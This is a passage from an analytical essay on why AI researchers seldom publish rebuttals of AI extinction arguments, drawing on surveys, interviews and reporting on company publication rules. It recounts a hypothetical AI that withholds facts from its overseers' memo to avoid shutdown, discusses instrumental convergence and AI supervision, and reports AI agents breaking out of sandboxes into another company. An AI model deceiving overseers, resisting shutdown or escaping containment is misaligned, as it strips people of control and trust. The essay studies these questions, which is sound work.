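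The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about the danger and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, arguing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

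This counts somewhat against the no-answer explanation, which predicts that some sceptics will change their minds once they look closely. These sceptics studied the argument for weeks, with help from people who believed it, and kept their views. But they also found no objection that persuaded the believers, and they presumably would have if the argument were obviously bad.

Part of the disagreement was about speed. When the institute asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A sceptic with this view may accept most of the steps in the core argument but expect them to take centuries, which leaves little to rebut except the timing.

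In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with events. The median superforecaster had expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but it did so in July 2025. Those misses ought to make people who rely on a slow timetable less comfortable. However, the participants who forecast the near future more accurately did not hold noticeably different views on extinction, so the comparison didn't settle who was right about that.

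Most of the sceptics in these projects were professional or amateur forecasters, so we can still do little more than guess how a sceptical machine learning professor would respond to the same treatment.

### What a thin response from academics would show

Open Philanthropy published the winners' names but not every entrant's occupation, so the winners' list can't rule out that dozens of machine learning professors wrote some of the 129 losing submissions. That seems unlikely, because most entrants had good reason to post their essays publicly, and few of the public essays were by machine learning professors.

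If hardly any machine learning researchers entered, one reason may be that few had heard of the contests. The Future Fund wanted entries posted or linked on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where relatively few academics spend their time, and commenters urged Beckstead to advertise in laboratories and universities. The fund did contact philosophers. *Change Their Minds, Win Money*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes an email that called them "particularly well-equipped" for the task.

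Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of 10,000 sceptical machine learning researchers heard about a contest, 10% of those had a good objection ready, and 10% of those thought the odds worth the effort. The contest would receive five entries, even if 10% of all the sceptics, or a thousand researchers, had good objections ready.

The format also put some people off. Beckstead wanted arguments that would change a probability estimate, and a researcher who thinks such estimates are meaningless has no natural way to enter. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask whether anything justifies the specific estimates that people cite in policy debates. They object to putting any figure on extinction for governments to act on, and that objection would not have fitted easily into a contest about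 whether the figure should be 15% or 7%. Open Philanthropy's 2023 rules left more room for it, because an essay could win by clarifying concepts.

A prize also doesn't change most of the other terms in the decision rule. It doesn't count as a publication, although it can have some career value, since Oregon State ran an admiring profile of Pope after he won. It also doesn't reduce friction with an employer. The Future Fund's terms required entrants to confirm that no contract with a current or former employer conflicted with their entry. An academic could probably confirm this easily, but someone at an AI company might have to ask their employer.

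Some of the philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous article objected to the money itself. One compared Bankman-Fried to the Koch brothers, who fund libertarian causes, and complained that a rich man was steering public discussion towards his own obsessions. The same commenter argued that even critical articles about killer robots keep people talking about killer robots, and so take attention away from problems like climate change and American health care. On this view, any rebuttal, paid or not, does some harm even when its argument is right, and a bigger prize does more harm by attracting more people to the subject.

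## What researchers say when asked directly

A private interview avoids most of the drawbacks of publishing a rebuttal. It takes an hour instead of weeks, no reviewer has to approve it, and if the interviewer leaves out the names, colleagues and employers don't have to find out. So if many machine learning researchers have a good answer to the AI risk argument and keep it to themselves for professional reasons, we should expect some of them to give it to an interviewer who asks.

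In 2022 Vael Gates asked researchers whether they found the AI risk argument valid. Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether they knew its vocabulary. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked what worried them most. The three studies measured different things, since a researcher can think the argument is sound and still worry more about misinformation, or can have no opinion of the argument because they have never read it.

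### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held the interviews in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the 97 people at random from 2021 NeurIPS and ICML submissions, and the other five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post about 11 of the conversations, describes 40- to 60-minute video calls with people whom Gates had emailed without prior contact and paid for their time. Eighty-three of the 97 agreed to share their transcripts anonymously.

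Gates described an imaginary AI that runs a company. Its owner has told it to maximise profit without exploiting people, but nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. That argument is roughly the first step of the core argument.

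In the next part of the story, the AI has to write a one-page memo to get human approval for any big plan. It notices that certain facts make people shut it down, so it leaves them out. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, but it can't make a profit if it is off. Gates asked about the instrumental convergence argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited.

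The project's statistical report, *analyze transcripts*, shows that 55 people called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, while 40 answered but never did. Fifty-five people also called the second argument valid, though not all the same ones, and 36 answered but never did. The rest gave no clear answer.

At least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation, since 58 called it invalid at some point and only 40 never called it valid. At least 15 did the same with the second argument. Some of them may have accepted that an AI would misunderstand its instructions but not that this was dangerous. Still, giving both answers suggests that they were working out what they thought as they talked, rather than repeating a rebuttal they had had ready for years.

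Common objections to the first argument were that:

- engineers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI
- people's goals conflict with each other's too, and we live with that
- developers will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them
- nobody will write the AI's objective in a way that causes the danger
- an AI doesn't have to match human wishes perfectly.

The two most common objections to the second argument were that designers wouldn't choose an objective with this problem, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. When the discussion went further, 17 people said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem, and 11 said that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Another seven said they would need to know the type of AGI before they could discuss its safety.

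Several of these replies could be developed into rebuttals, but they still leave out the hard part. In the memo story, people already supervise the AI, and it misleads them. Supervision by other AI systems is a better reply, because those systems could read far more than one page, but someone would have to explain why they would report what they found. The story is also meant to apply to almost any objective, so a researcher who says designers would choose a better one needs to say what it might be.

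Gates had a similar impression, writing in the comments on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most people in the conference sample hadn't thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead or heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. Gates also found their arguments generally less carefully thought through than those of the few people chosen for their views on safety. But in another commenter's experience, many AI researchers had read at least part of *Superintelligence* and held more nuanced views than safety researchers assumed.

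This is evidence against the simplest version of the incentive explanation, in which researchers have already worked out rebuttals but don't publish them. But an interview only saves researchers the effort of writing up an answer they already have. If nobody rewards them for thinking about the subject, they may never get beyond a first reply, so incentives could explain the silence even if interviews turn up no unpublished rebuttals.

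The interviews have other limits. People who accept a paid invitation from a stranger may be more open to new ideas than their colleagues. Gates belonged to the alignment community and was, by Gates's own account, noticeably friendly, so some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness. An hour is also short for discussing two arguments and when AGI will arrive, though someone with a decisive objection should be able to state it in five minutes.

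### What stayed with them

In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes. Twelve said it had led them to do something new in their work.

These 42 responses would support the no-answer explanation if they came from converts, but Gates asked only for a yes or no, not for the direction of the change. A researcher who later thought of a better objection could truthfully have said yes. Of the 47 respondents who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. *analyze transcripts* attributes this to unconvinced people finding the discussion intellectually interesting, which seems about right.

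Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the interview. The true share is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their mind. Even so, these researchers seem to have changed their views more in an hour than the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did in eight weeks. Many of the researchers were hearing about the dispute for the first time, whereas the forecasters already knew it.

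The results also fit slightly poorly with the dismissal explanation. People who accepted both arguments had notably higher h-indices, a measure of how much other researchers cite their work, and tended to be at higher-ranked universities. If the arguments were obviously weak, the most accomplished researchers should have been the quickest to reject them. The report's analysts compared a great many variables, so some patterns would appear by chance, and they warn against calling the correlations significant. Still, there is no sign that more accomplished researchers were more likely to reject the arguments.

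### Careers, status and other priorities

None of Gates's main questions was about why the researcher hadn't published a rebuttal. The closest was whether they would work on alignment, which 55 people answered in some form. Thirteen were interested but held back, and almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. People who weren't interested tended to say that the problem wasn't theirs to solve and they had other priorities, or that they first wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems.

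The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) blamed "the funding structure, and the incentive structure for the scientists" for holding the field back. The interviewee said that companies make money from small gains in performance, so work on those gains gets funded, and that most papers at the major conferences only show that a method beats its competitors. The complaint was about the lack of work on how neural networks function, not about a lack of rebuttals.

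The neuroscientist had not heard of AI alignment, and completely agreed with Gates's first argument on hearing it. Asked what it would take to work on the problem, the neuroscientist wanted evidence that the danger was only a few years away, and said, "I have my own interests and priorities." The neuroscientist thought general AI was more than 50 years off, and that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely to bring society down. In the decision rule, this makes *V*, the value of settling the question, low and *O*, the value of other work, high. If a conference had invited this researcher to write a position paper, it would probably have been about understanding neural networks.

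In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates (2022) spoke to a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto who was already worried about AI and had spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Duvenaud guessed that status was his main motive for doing research. He also said he had started several papers on AI safety and abandoned them halfway. He and his collaborators would identify a problem but could only explain it and demonstrate it in a toy world. After they had thought about it for a while, the point seemed too obvious to publish.

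One such point was that a machine that learns what people want by watching them shouldn't conclude that a distracted driver wanted to crash. Duvenaud said that almost every time he abandoned a paper making a point like this, someone else wrote the same paper and it turned out to be useful. He wished he had finished some of them.

Those papers would have supported concern about AI, but a sceptic could drop a rebuttal for the same reason. An objection that seems clever at first can seem trivial a few weeks later, especially in a field that prizes new results. A colleague would then assume the researcher thought the argument too silly to answer, when the researcher had an answer but thought it too simple. This combines the incentive and dismissal explanations. A conference track or a prize would not necessarily help, because the author has to believe the point is worth making.

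Duvenaud also expected a "coming war" over AI safety as critics began to attack the field, but he didn't give this as a reason for abandoning the papers.

### What researchers know about the argument

The unfamiliarity explanation relies heavily on Field's survey of 111 experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the survey.

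In Field's detailed results, 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it. If three position-paper reviewers were picked at random from such a group, the chance that none knew even a little about it would be 0.63³, or 25%. Using the abstract's description would give 0.79³, or 49%.

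51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so even some of the 63% who were unfamiliar with the term seem to have accepted the idea. Knowledge of specialist vocabulary is also a harsh test, since about 43% of the same experts were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard term in machine learning theory.

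Gates's interviews show the same gap between knowing the vocabulary and accepting the argument. About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of those who hadn't heard of alignment, 30 people, or roughly half, called Gates's first argument valid, compared with nearly two thirds of those who had. So unfamiliarity may explain why many researchers haven't written about the argument, but it explains much less about why they doubt it.

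About 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to keep it in mind. The first statement also doesn't mention extinction, so someone worried only about terrorists using AI could agree with it.

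#### Whether ignorance causes doubt

Experts who knew less about alignment were less worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, only 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

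But the relationship could run the other way. People who already worry about AI read about it, and a few of them become safety researchers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

The safety researchers alone could produce most of that. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average answer to the statement about overstated risks was 1.57, while the average for everyone was 3.13. With safety researchers at 9.3% of the sample and a standard deviation of 1.19, the correlation between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement works out at about −0.42. Suppose that being a safety researcher has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term (an invented but plausible figure), and that among everybody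 else, and among the safety researchers themselves, knowing the term makes no difference to opinion. Then the correlation across the whole sample would be

$$0.5 \times (-0.42) = -0.21$$

which is nearly as strong as the one Field found. Field's figures therefore can't show that an ordinary machine learning professor would worry more after reading the literature.

Field ran a small experiment to test whether a short reading would change people's opinions. Each person read one of four passages, chosen at random: one by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. People's opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and the reading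 took less than five minutes, so one can't conclude much about what a whole book would do.

A longer text might not be more convincing. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes how machine learning researchers rated several introductions to AI safety. They preferred posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine learning researcher, and tended not to like the pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith is known for setting out the argument about power-seeking AI premise by premise, which is the developed form that sceptics supposedly need to see. The philosophers who rebut AI risk arguments like numbered premises, but machine learning researchers may be put off by them.

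Some of Field's respondents did give reasons for their doubts. One objected to a passage that predicted AI progress by extending a trend. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The respondent pointed out that if this continued forever, transistors would end up smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. The respondent made this fair point in a few lines, without being offered a publication, but it challenges the timetable rather than the core argument.

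### What worries them most

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey. They emailed 99,516 researchers with AI papers on arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses, and they believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They ran it in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. The question that got the most attention was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand, putting some of them in as many as three categories.

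Only 3.4% of the answers, or about 126, were about existential risk. Several other categories could also include a fear of losing control of AI:

| Category | Share of answers | What a typical answer said |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | We make important decisions with AI without knowing that it serves our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humanity goes extinct |
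| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People lose power as AI becomes more capable and general |

These shares add up to 12%. The true share who worried most about losing control is probably between 3.4% and 12%, because one answer could count in several categories and some of these people may have had something milder in mind. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Karanam still thought, correctly, that such fears were a small part of the picture. Malicious use alone came to 10.6%.

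The result is good evidence about researchers' priorities but weak evidence about what they think of the AI risk argument. A researcher might well answer "misinformation" if they believed every step of the argument but didn't expect AGI for a hundred years, if they thought they had refuted it, or if they had never heard it.

Question wording makes a big difference. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of AI progress leading to catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Both results could be right even if the same people had answered both surveys. Many people, for example, accept that they have a fair chance of dying of heart disease but would name something else if asked what most worries them this week.

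About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Most researchers who expect AGI must either reject a later step in the risk argument, expect the danger to be far off, or not have thought about it. The survey results don't show how many fall into each group, though the first group would be the natural people to write a rebuttal.

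In an answer categorized as malicious use, one researcher said they were worried not about a superintelligent AI going rogue but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Like Mitchell's remark to *El País*, the answer gives a conclusion without saying which step of the risk argument fails. The researcher wasn't asked for more, and a survey form isn't suited to a detailed argument.

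Another 5.1% of the answers, or about 190, were mainly about hype. One respondent complained that people either oversell AI or treat it as evil, as if we lived in a science-fiction film. Exaggeration is these researchers' main concern, so some of them should care a lot about correcting it, and exaggerated talk of extinction would be an obvious target. If even 5% of this group had written a careful rebuttal, there would be nine or ten. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation for their silence, which makes other deterrents, or difficulty in finding an answer, more likely.

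O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results, partly because people who answer such surveys are unlikely to represent the whole field. They are less cautious when they call the 3% a corrective to the focus on long-term risk in AI safety, and take their results as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". To know whether researchers see it that way, one would need to ask them about the argument itself.

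They also criticise the AI Impacts survey because its organisers focus on existential risk and because it treats researchers as able to predict the future. Like the Future Fund's contest, such a survey gives people who think the question is a bad one little chance to say so.

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to answer a survey because he rejected its framing. A survey takes far less time than a paper, and his career was hardly at stake, so incentives don't easily explain the refusal. Unfamiliarity doesn't either, since he knew enough about the questions to object to them. The dismissal explanation comes closest, because he thought answering on those terms was a mistake, but his objection to the framing is a reason that a defender of the argument could try to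 answer.

In the data, a refusal like his looks the same as an email that went to spam. Roughly nine in ten of the people Field and O'Donovan's team contacted never completed a survey, and nobody knows how many of them had a reason for not doing so.

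## Researchers employed by AI companies

Researchers at AI companies usually need permission to publish. A company that disliked a rebuttal of an AI risk argument could refuse permission, ask for changes until the author gave up, or hold the rebuttal against the author at the next promotion. All of this falls under *E* in the decision rule. But a company that fears regulation might instead give the author paid time to write, which would make *E* negative. Employers can therefore explain the lack of rebuttals only if they discourage them, and it isn't obvious that they do.

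### What company leaders want people to believe

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A researcher at one of these companies who published a rebuttal would seem to be contradicting their chief executive.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the statement is one sentence long and contains no argument. Someone could reject all five steps of the core argument and still sign it out of fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus. An executive might also welcome an employee showing that AI won't cause a disaster in one particular way, since customers and governments want to hear that the company's products are under control.

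Some leaders have a more direct reason to want a good rebuttal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the top backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that sees most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An OpenAI employee who refuted the case for extinction would contradict a statement that Altman signed but help a campaign that Brockman helps fund. It's hard to say whether this would help or hurt the employee's career overall.

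### What the companies hold back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement to get several approvals before publication. The embargo applied to "strategic" work on generative AI. One researcher doubted that the company would release the transformer paper if it were written today. That paper introduced the design behind current language models.

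Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind's concerns went beyond trade secrets, and it also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied, in Berkowitz's summary, that the rules spare researchers wasted effort by making clear early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

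Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine learning systems, had left DeepMind a month earlier for a related reason. In *Career Update* (2025), he writes that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing them through regardless of the rules. He wanted to write scientific papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He moved to Anthropic, which he thought shared his view that companies should publish security research, but he acknowledged that he had received special treatment and that others might not get the same assurances.

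Meta had long allowed more freedom. But Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reports that in autumn 2025 the company told its research laboratory, FAIR, to put papers through an additional review before publication. According to Heise's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing. The same article reports that FAIR's scientists were to put more energy into products and less into papers. A company can discourage rebuttals this way even if nobody there objects to them, because a researcher with a product deadline would have to write one in their own time.

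In December 2025 *Wired* reported, based on four sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and being a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The team's head reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, an executive known for damage control. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, 2025).

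That reply doesn't contradict Cunningham, since a team can study more subjects and still avoid unwelcome conclusions. But if his complaint is right, OpenAI was discouraging bad news about AI. A rebuttal of the argument that AI risks human extinction would be good news, so an advocacy arm would presumably want to publish it.

### Whether these rules would catch a rebuttal

None of these cases involved a rebuttal of an AI risk argument. Most concerned designs a competitor could copy or results that were awkward for the company. A philosophical objection to instrumental convergence contains neither, so a reviewer who was only enforcing the rules would have no reason to block it.

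Sceptics who rely on experiments could have more trouble publishing. A common reason for doubting the danger is that current systems fail at simple tasks. Someone at Google DeepMind who wanted to show this with data would naturally test Gemini, which might make Google's model look bad, and then compare it with OpenAI's, which might expose a competitor's weaknesses. Researchers said that the company had held back papers of both kinds. The paper could therefore be held back whatever anyone there thought about extinction.

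Machine learning researchers can add experiments to the philosophers' debate. An employee of a leading company is well placed to run them, but the company wants to keep the details of how it trains its models secret. A professor doesn't need a company's approval to publish, but usually can't afford to train the models.

The rules now also affect people outside the companies. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new independent evaluators, according to *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a summary by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина of Reuters reporting from October 2026. Anthropic says that the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it doesn't insist on editing whole reports but usually removes confidential information. It also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on a hacking incident, though the researchers said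 that their main findings remained. Evaluators who found that a model reliably accepted shutdown would have to go through the same review, though the company would probably welcome that result.

### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could warn about AI without considering the effect on Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives this reason, as Hinton did at the time. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly, so he wasn't accusing anyone of censorship. He seems to have held back by his own choice, as many people would when talking about their employer.

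Hinton's case counts against the incentive explanation. He felt less free to say that AI is dangerous while he worked for a company that sells it. The same loyalty should make it easier for a colleague to say that AI is safe. No prominent researcher seems to have left an AI company in order to say that the danger is exaggerated.

That doesn't prove that sceptics inside the companies feel free to speak. Someone who expects nothing much to happen has little reason to give up a good job to say so. Sceptics could be under as much pressure as Hinton was and put up with it.

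Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there, first leading its policy research and then advising its leaders on whether they were ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gives limits on publishing as one of several reasons. He found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because the company had become so prominent and its output was reviewed from so many angles. He wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing policy.

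Brundage complains about delay and caution at OpenAI, which would affect a sceptic's essay too. He doesn't say that the company suppressed a particular conclusion. In the earlier example, the imaginary researcher felt that trouble with the employer was as bad as losing 2 weeks of work. Those 2 weeks could easily become 6 if several departments each wanted a meeting and a new draft, even if they all agreed with the researcher.

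He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. He writes that readers are right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest, and that they often dismiss industry claims about fast progress as hype. The problem is worse for a sceptic at an AI company, because an employee who writes that the company's product won't kill anyone sounds a bit like a tobacco company's doctor. Many readers would judge the argument by its author's employer, even though they could check each step themselves, and a researcher who expects that has less reason to write.

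Other OpenAI staff described stronger pressure. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024) reports that in June 2024 nine current and former employees complained publicly that the company was racing recklessly towards AGI and had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Several current employees endorsed their open letter anonymously for fear of retaliation. Altman had also quarrelled with Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over a paper she wrote that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024). An agreement not to criticise OpenAI would stop someone from calling the company careless, but not from disputing Bostrom's arguments.

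### Yann LeCun before and after Meta

Yann LeCun worked at Meta from 2013 until the end of 2025, mostly as its chief AI scientist, and spent years publicly arguing that AI would not wipe out humanity. While there, he co-wrote one of the few sceptical essays that Nielsen recommended. Meta evidently didn't object. Its leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and the company probably benefited commercially from having a famous scientist dismiss such fears. Google's AI chief did sign the statement, but a Google executive was still able to publish such views, co-writing a sceptical essay for the magazine *Noema* in 2023.

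LeCun's departure from Meta provides a useful comparison because he spoke about several subjects both while he had an employer to consider and afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, he had clashed with Meta over the new review of FAIR's papers, and in September 2025 he considered stepping down, partly because the company had made someone else chief scientist of its superintelligence group. That November he told colleagues he was leaving to start a company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview he gave as he was leaving, in which he admitted that Meta had published misleading test scores for Llama 4, its main language model.

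LeCun's stated views on extinction have not changed since he left Meta. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview from autumn 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". Leaving Meta therefore seems to have freed him to talk about bad test scores, but he had nothing new to say about AI risk. He is only one researcher, and an unusually outspoken one, but his case fits the pattern in the publication rules.

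LeCun did give Forlini a reason for one of his views. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a software company. LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, that OpenAI had horribly designed its sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain the agents), and that better engineering would have prevented the break-in.

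LeCun may be right about the sandboxes, but a machine that breaks into another company while doing exactly what someone asked is close to what the first step of the core argument predicts. To turn his remark into a rebuttal, he would have to explain why engineers will still be able to build a good enough sandbox when the system inside is much better than they are at finding holes. He no longer has an employer who could stop him from publishing one, but he is running a new company, which probably leaves him little time to write.

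LeCun's comments also have conflicting implications for whether AI companies would want their researchers to publish rebuttals. He told Forlini that warnings from Altman and Amodei were terrible marketing and bad for the whole industry. If so, their companies should be eager to publish rebuttals. But according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he also thinks the real risk is that large firms will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. If talk of extinction helps them do that, they would want their sceptics to keep quiet. Both could be true, since strict rules might hurt every company but hurt small ones most. LeCun isn't a neutral judge, because he now owns a small AI company.

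### Firings and open dissent in 2026

The clearest recent case of an employer punishing researchers involved people who were worried about AI. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking secrets about its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. It fired all three a week later, as Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes.

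OpenAI said that the three employees had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Balesni and Korbak said that company leaders had cited the disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI said that their use of the messaging app was unapproved but was not the only reason for firing them. Wang said the company told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she said she had done by mistake after asking OpenAI to remove her access. All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being a source for the press. Balesni later wrote that the company had complained in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

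Outsiders can't tell who is right. In either case, the subject was the design of OpenAI's models and contact with people outside the company who might learn about it. The company had fired two other researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had also worked on safety.

The firings could still discourage sceptics from writing rebuttals. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. Sceptics who want to state an AI risk argument fairly would benefit from showing a draft to people who defend it, many of whom work at places like Redwood. An employee who thinks a friendly exchange with Greenblatt could lead to a meeting with the security team may avoid it, and so write a worse rebuttal or none at all.

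Senior researchers have much less to fear. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite scientists at OpenAI and other leading companies who are outspoken online and have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. The companies can't easily replace them. Turner, who had earlier criticised his own theorem about power-seeking, spent months at Google DeepMind campaigning against a contract with the Pentagon. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative terms and posted his objections in a staff discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with hearts. Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner resigned, but he doesn't describe anyone forbidding him to object. Researchers who can oppose their employer over a military contract could surely publish an essay about instrumental convergence.

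In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction that millions of people heard about. Altman and Amodei then endorsed "pacing", or slowing down, the most advanced AI research. A rebuttal by one of their employees would now undercut a policy the two men have asked for, as well as the one-sentence statement they signed in 2023. If employers started to discourage rebuttals, this would be a likely time, but the endorsements can't explain why so few rebuttals appeared before them.

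### Who works there

Perhaps few people at these companies are sceptics to begin with. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that employees "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus (2026) rejects that prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but accepts that Coxon was in a position to know what people there commonly, if not universally, thought. LeCun, who thinks the fear is paranoia, also assumes that many people in the laboratories have it.

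If many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic accept the AI risk arguments, that would largely explain why they don't publish rebuttals. They may have been persuaded by examining the arguments while working closely with the technology, which could support the no-answer explanation, that researchers don't publish rebuttals because they have none. But people who are already worried about AI risk also apply for jobs where they can work on it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how it was run, and have presumably hired people who share their concerns. Separating these two possibilities would require a survey of what staff believed when they joined, and nobody has published one.

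The companies are also hiring former outside critics. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists three economists and two philosophy professors who left university posts for Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the first half of 2026. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, economics and political science is between $80,000 and $124,000, and a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Philosophers have written most of the careful rebuttals so far, while working for employers that did not object. If more of them move to AI companies, their next papers may have to go through company review.

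### How much suppression could stay hidden

In the documented cases, AI companies have pressured researchers not to disclose technical details that a competitor could use, results that embarrass the company's products, or findings about economic harm. OpenAI has also pressured researchers not to talk to outsiders unsupervised. Hinton held back warnings about danger before he resigned, but by his own choice. There is no documented case of a company blocking a rebuttal of an AI risk argument or punishing its author.

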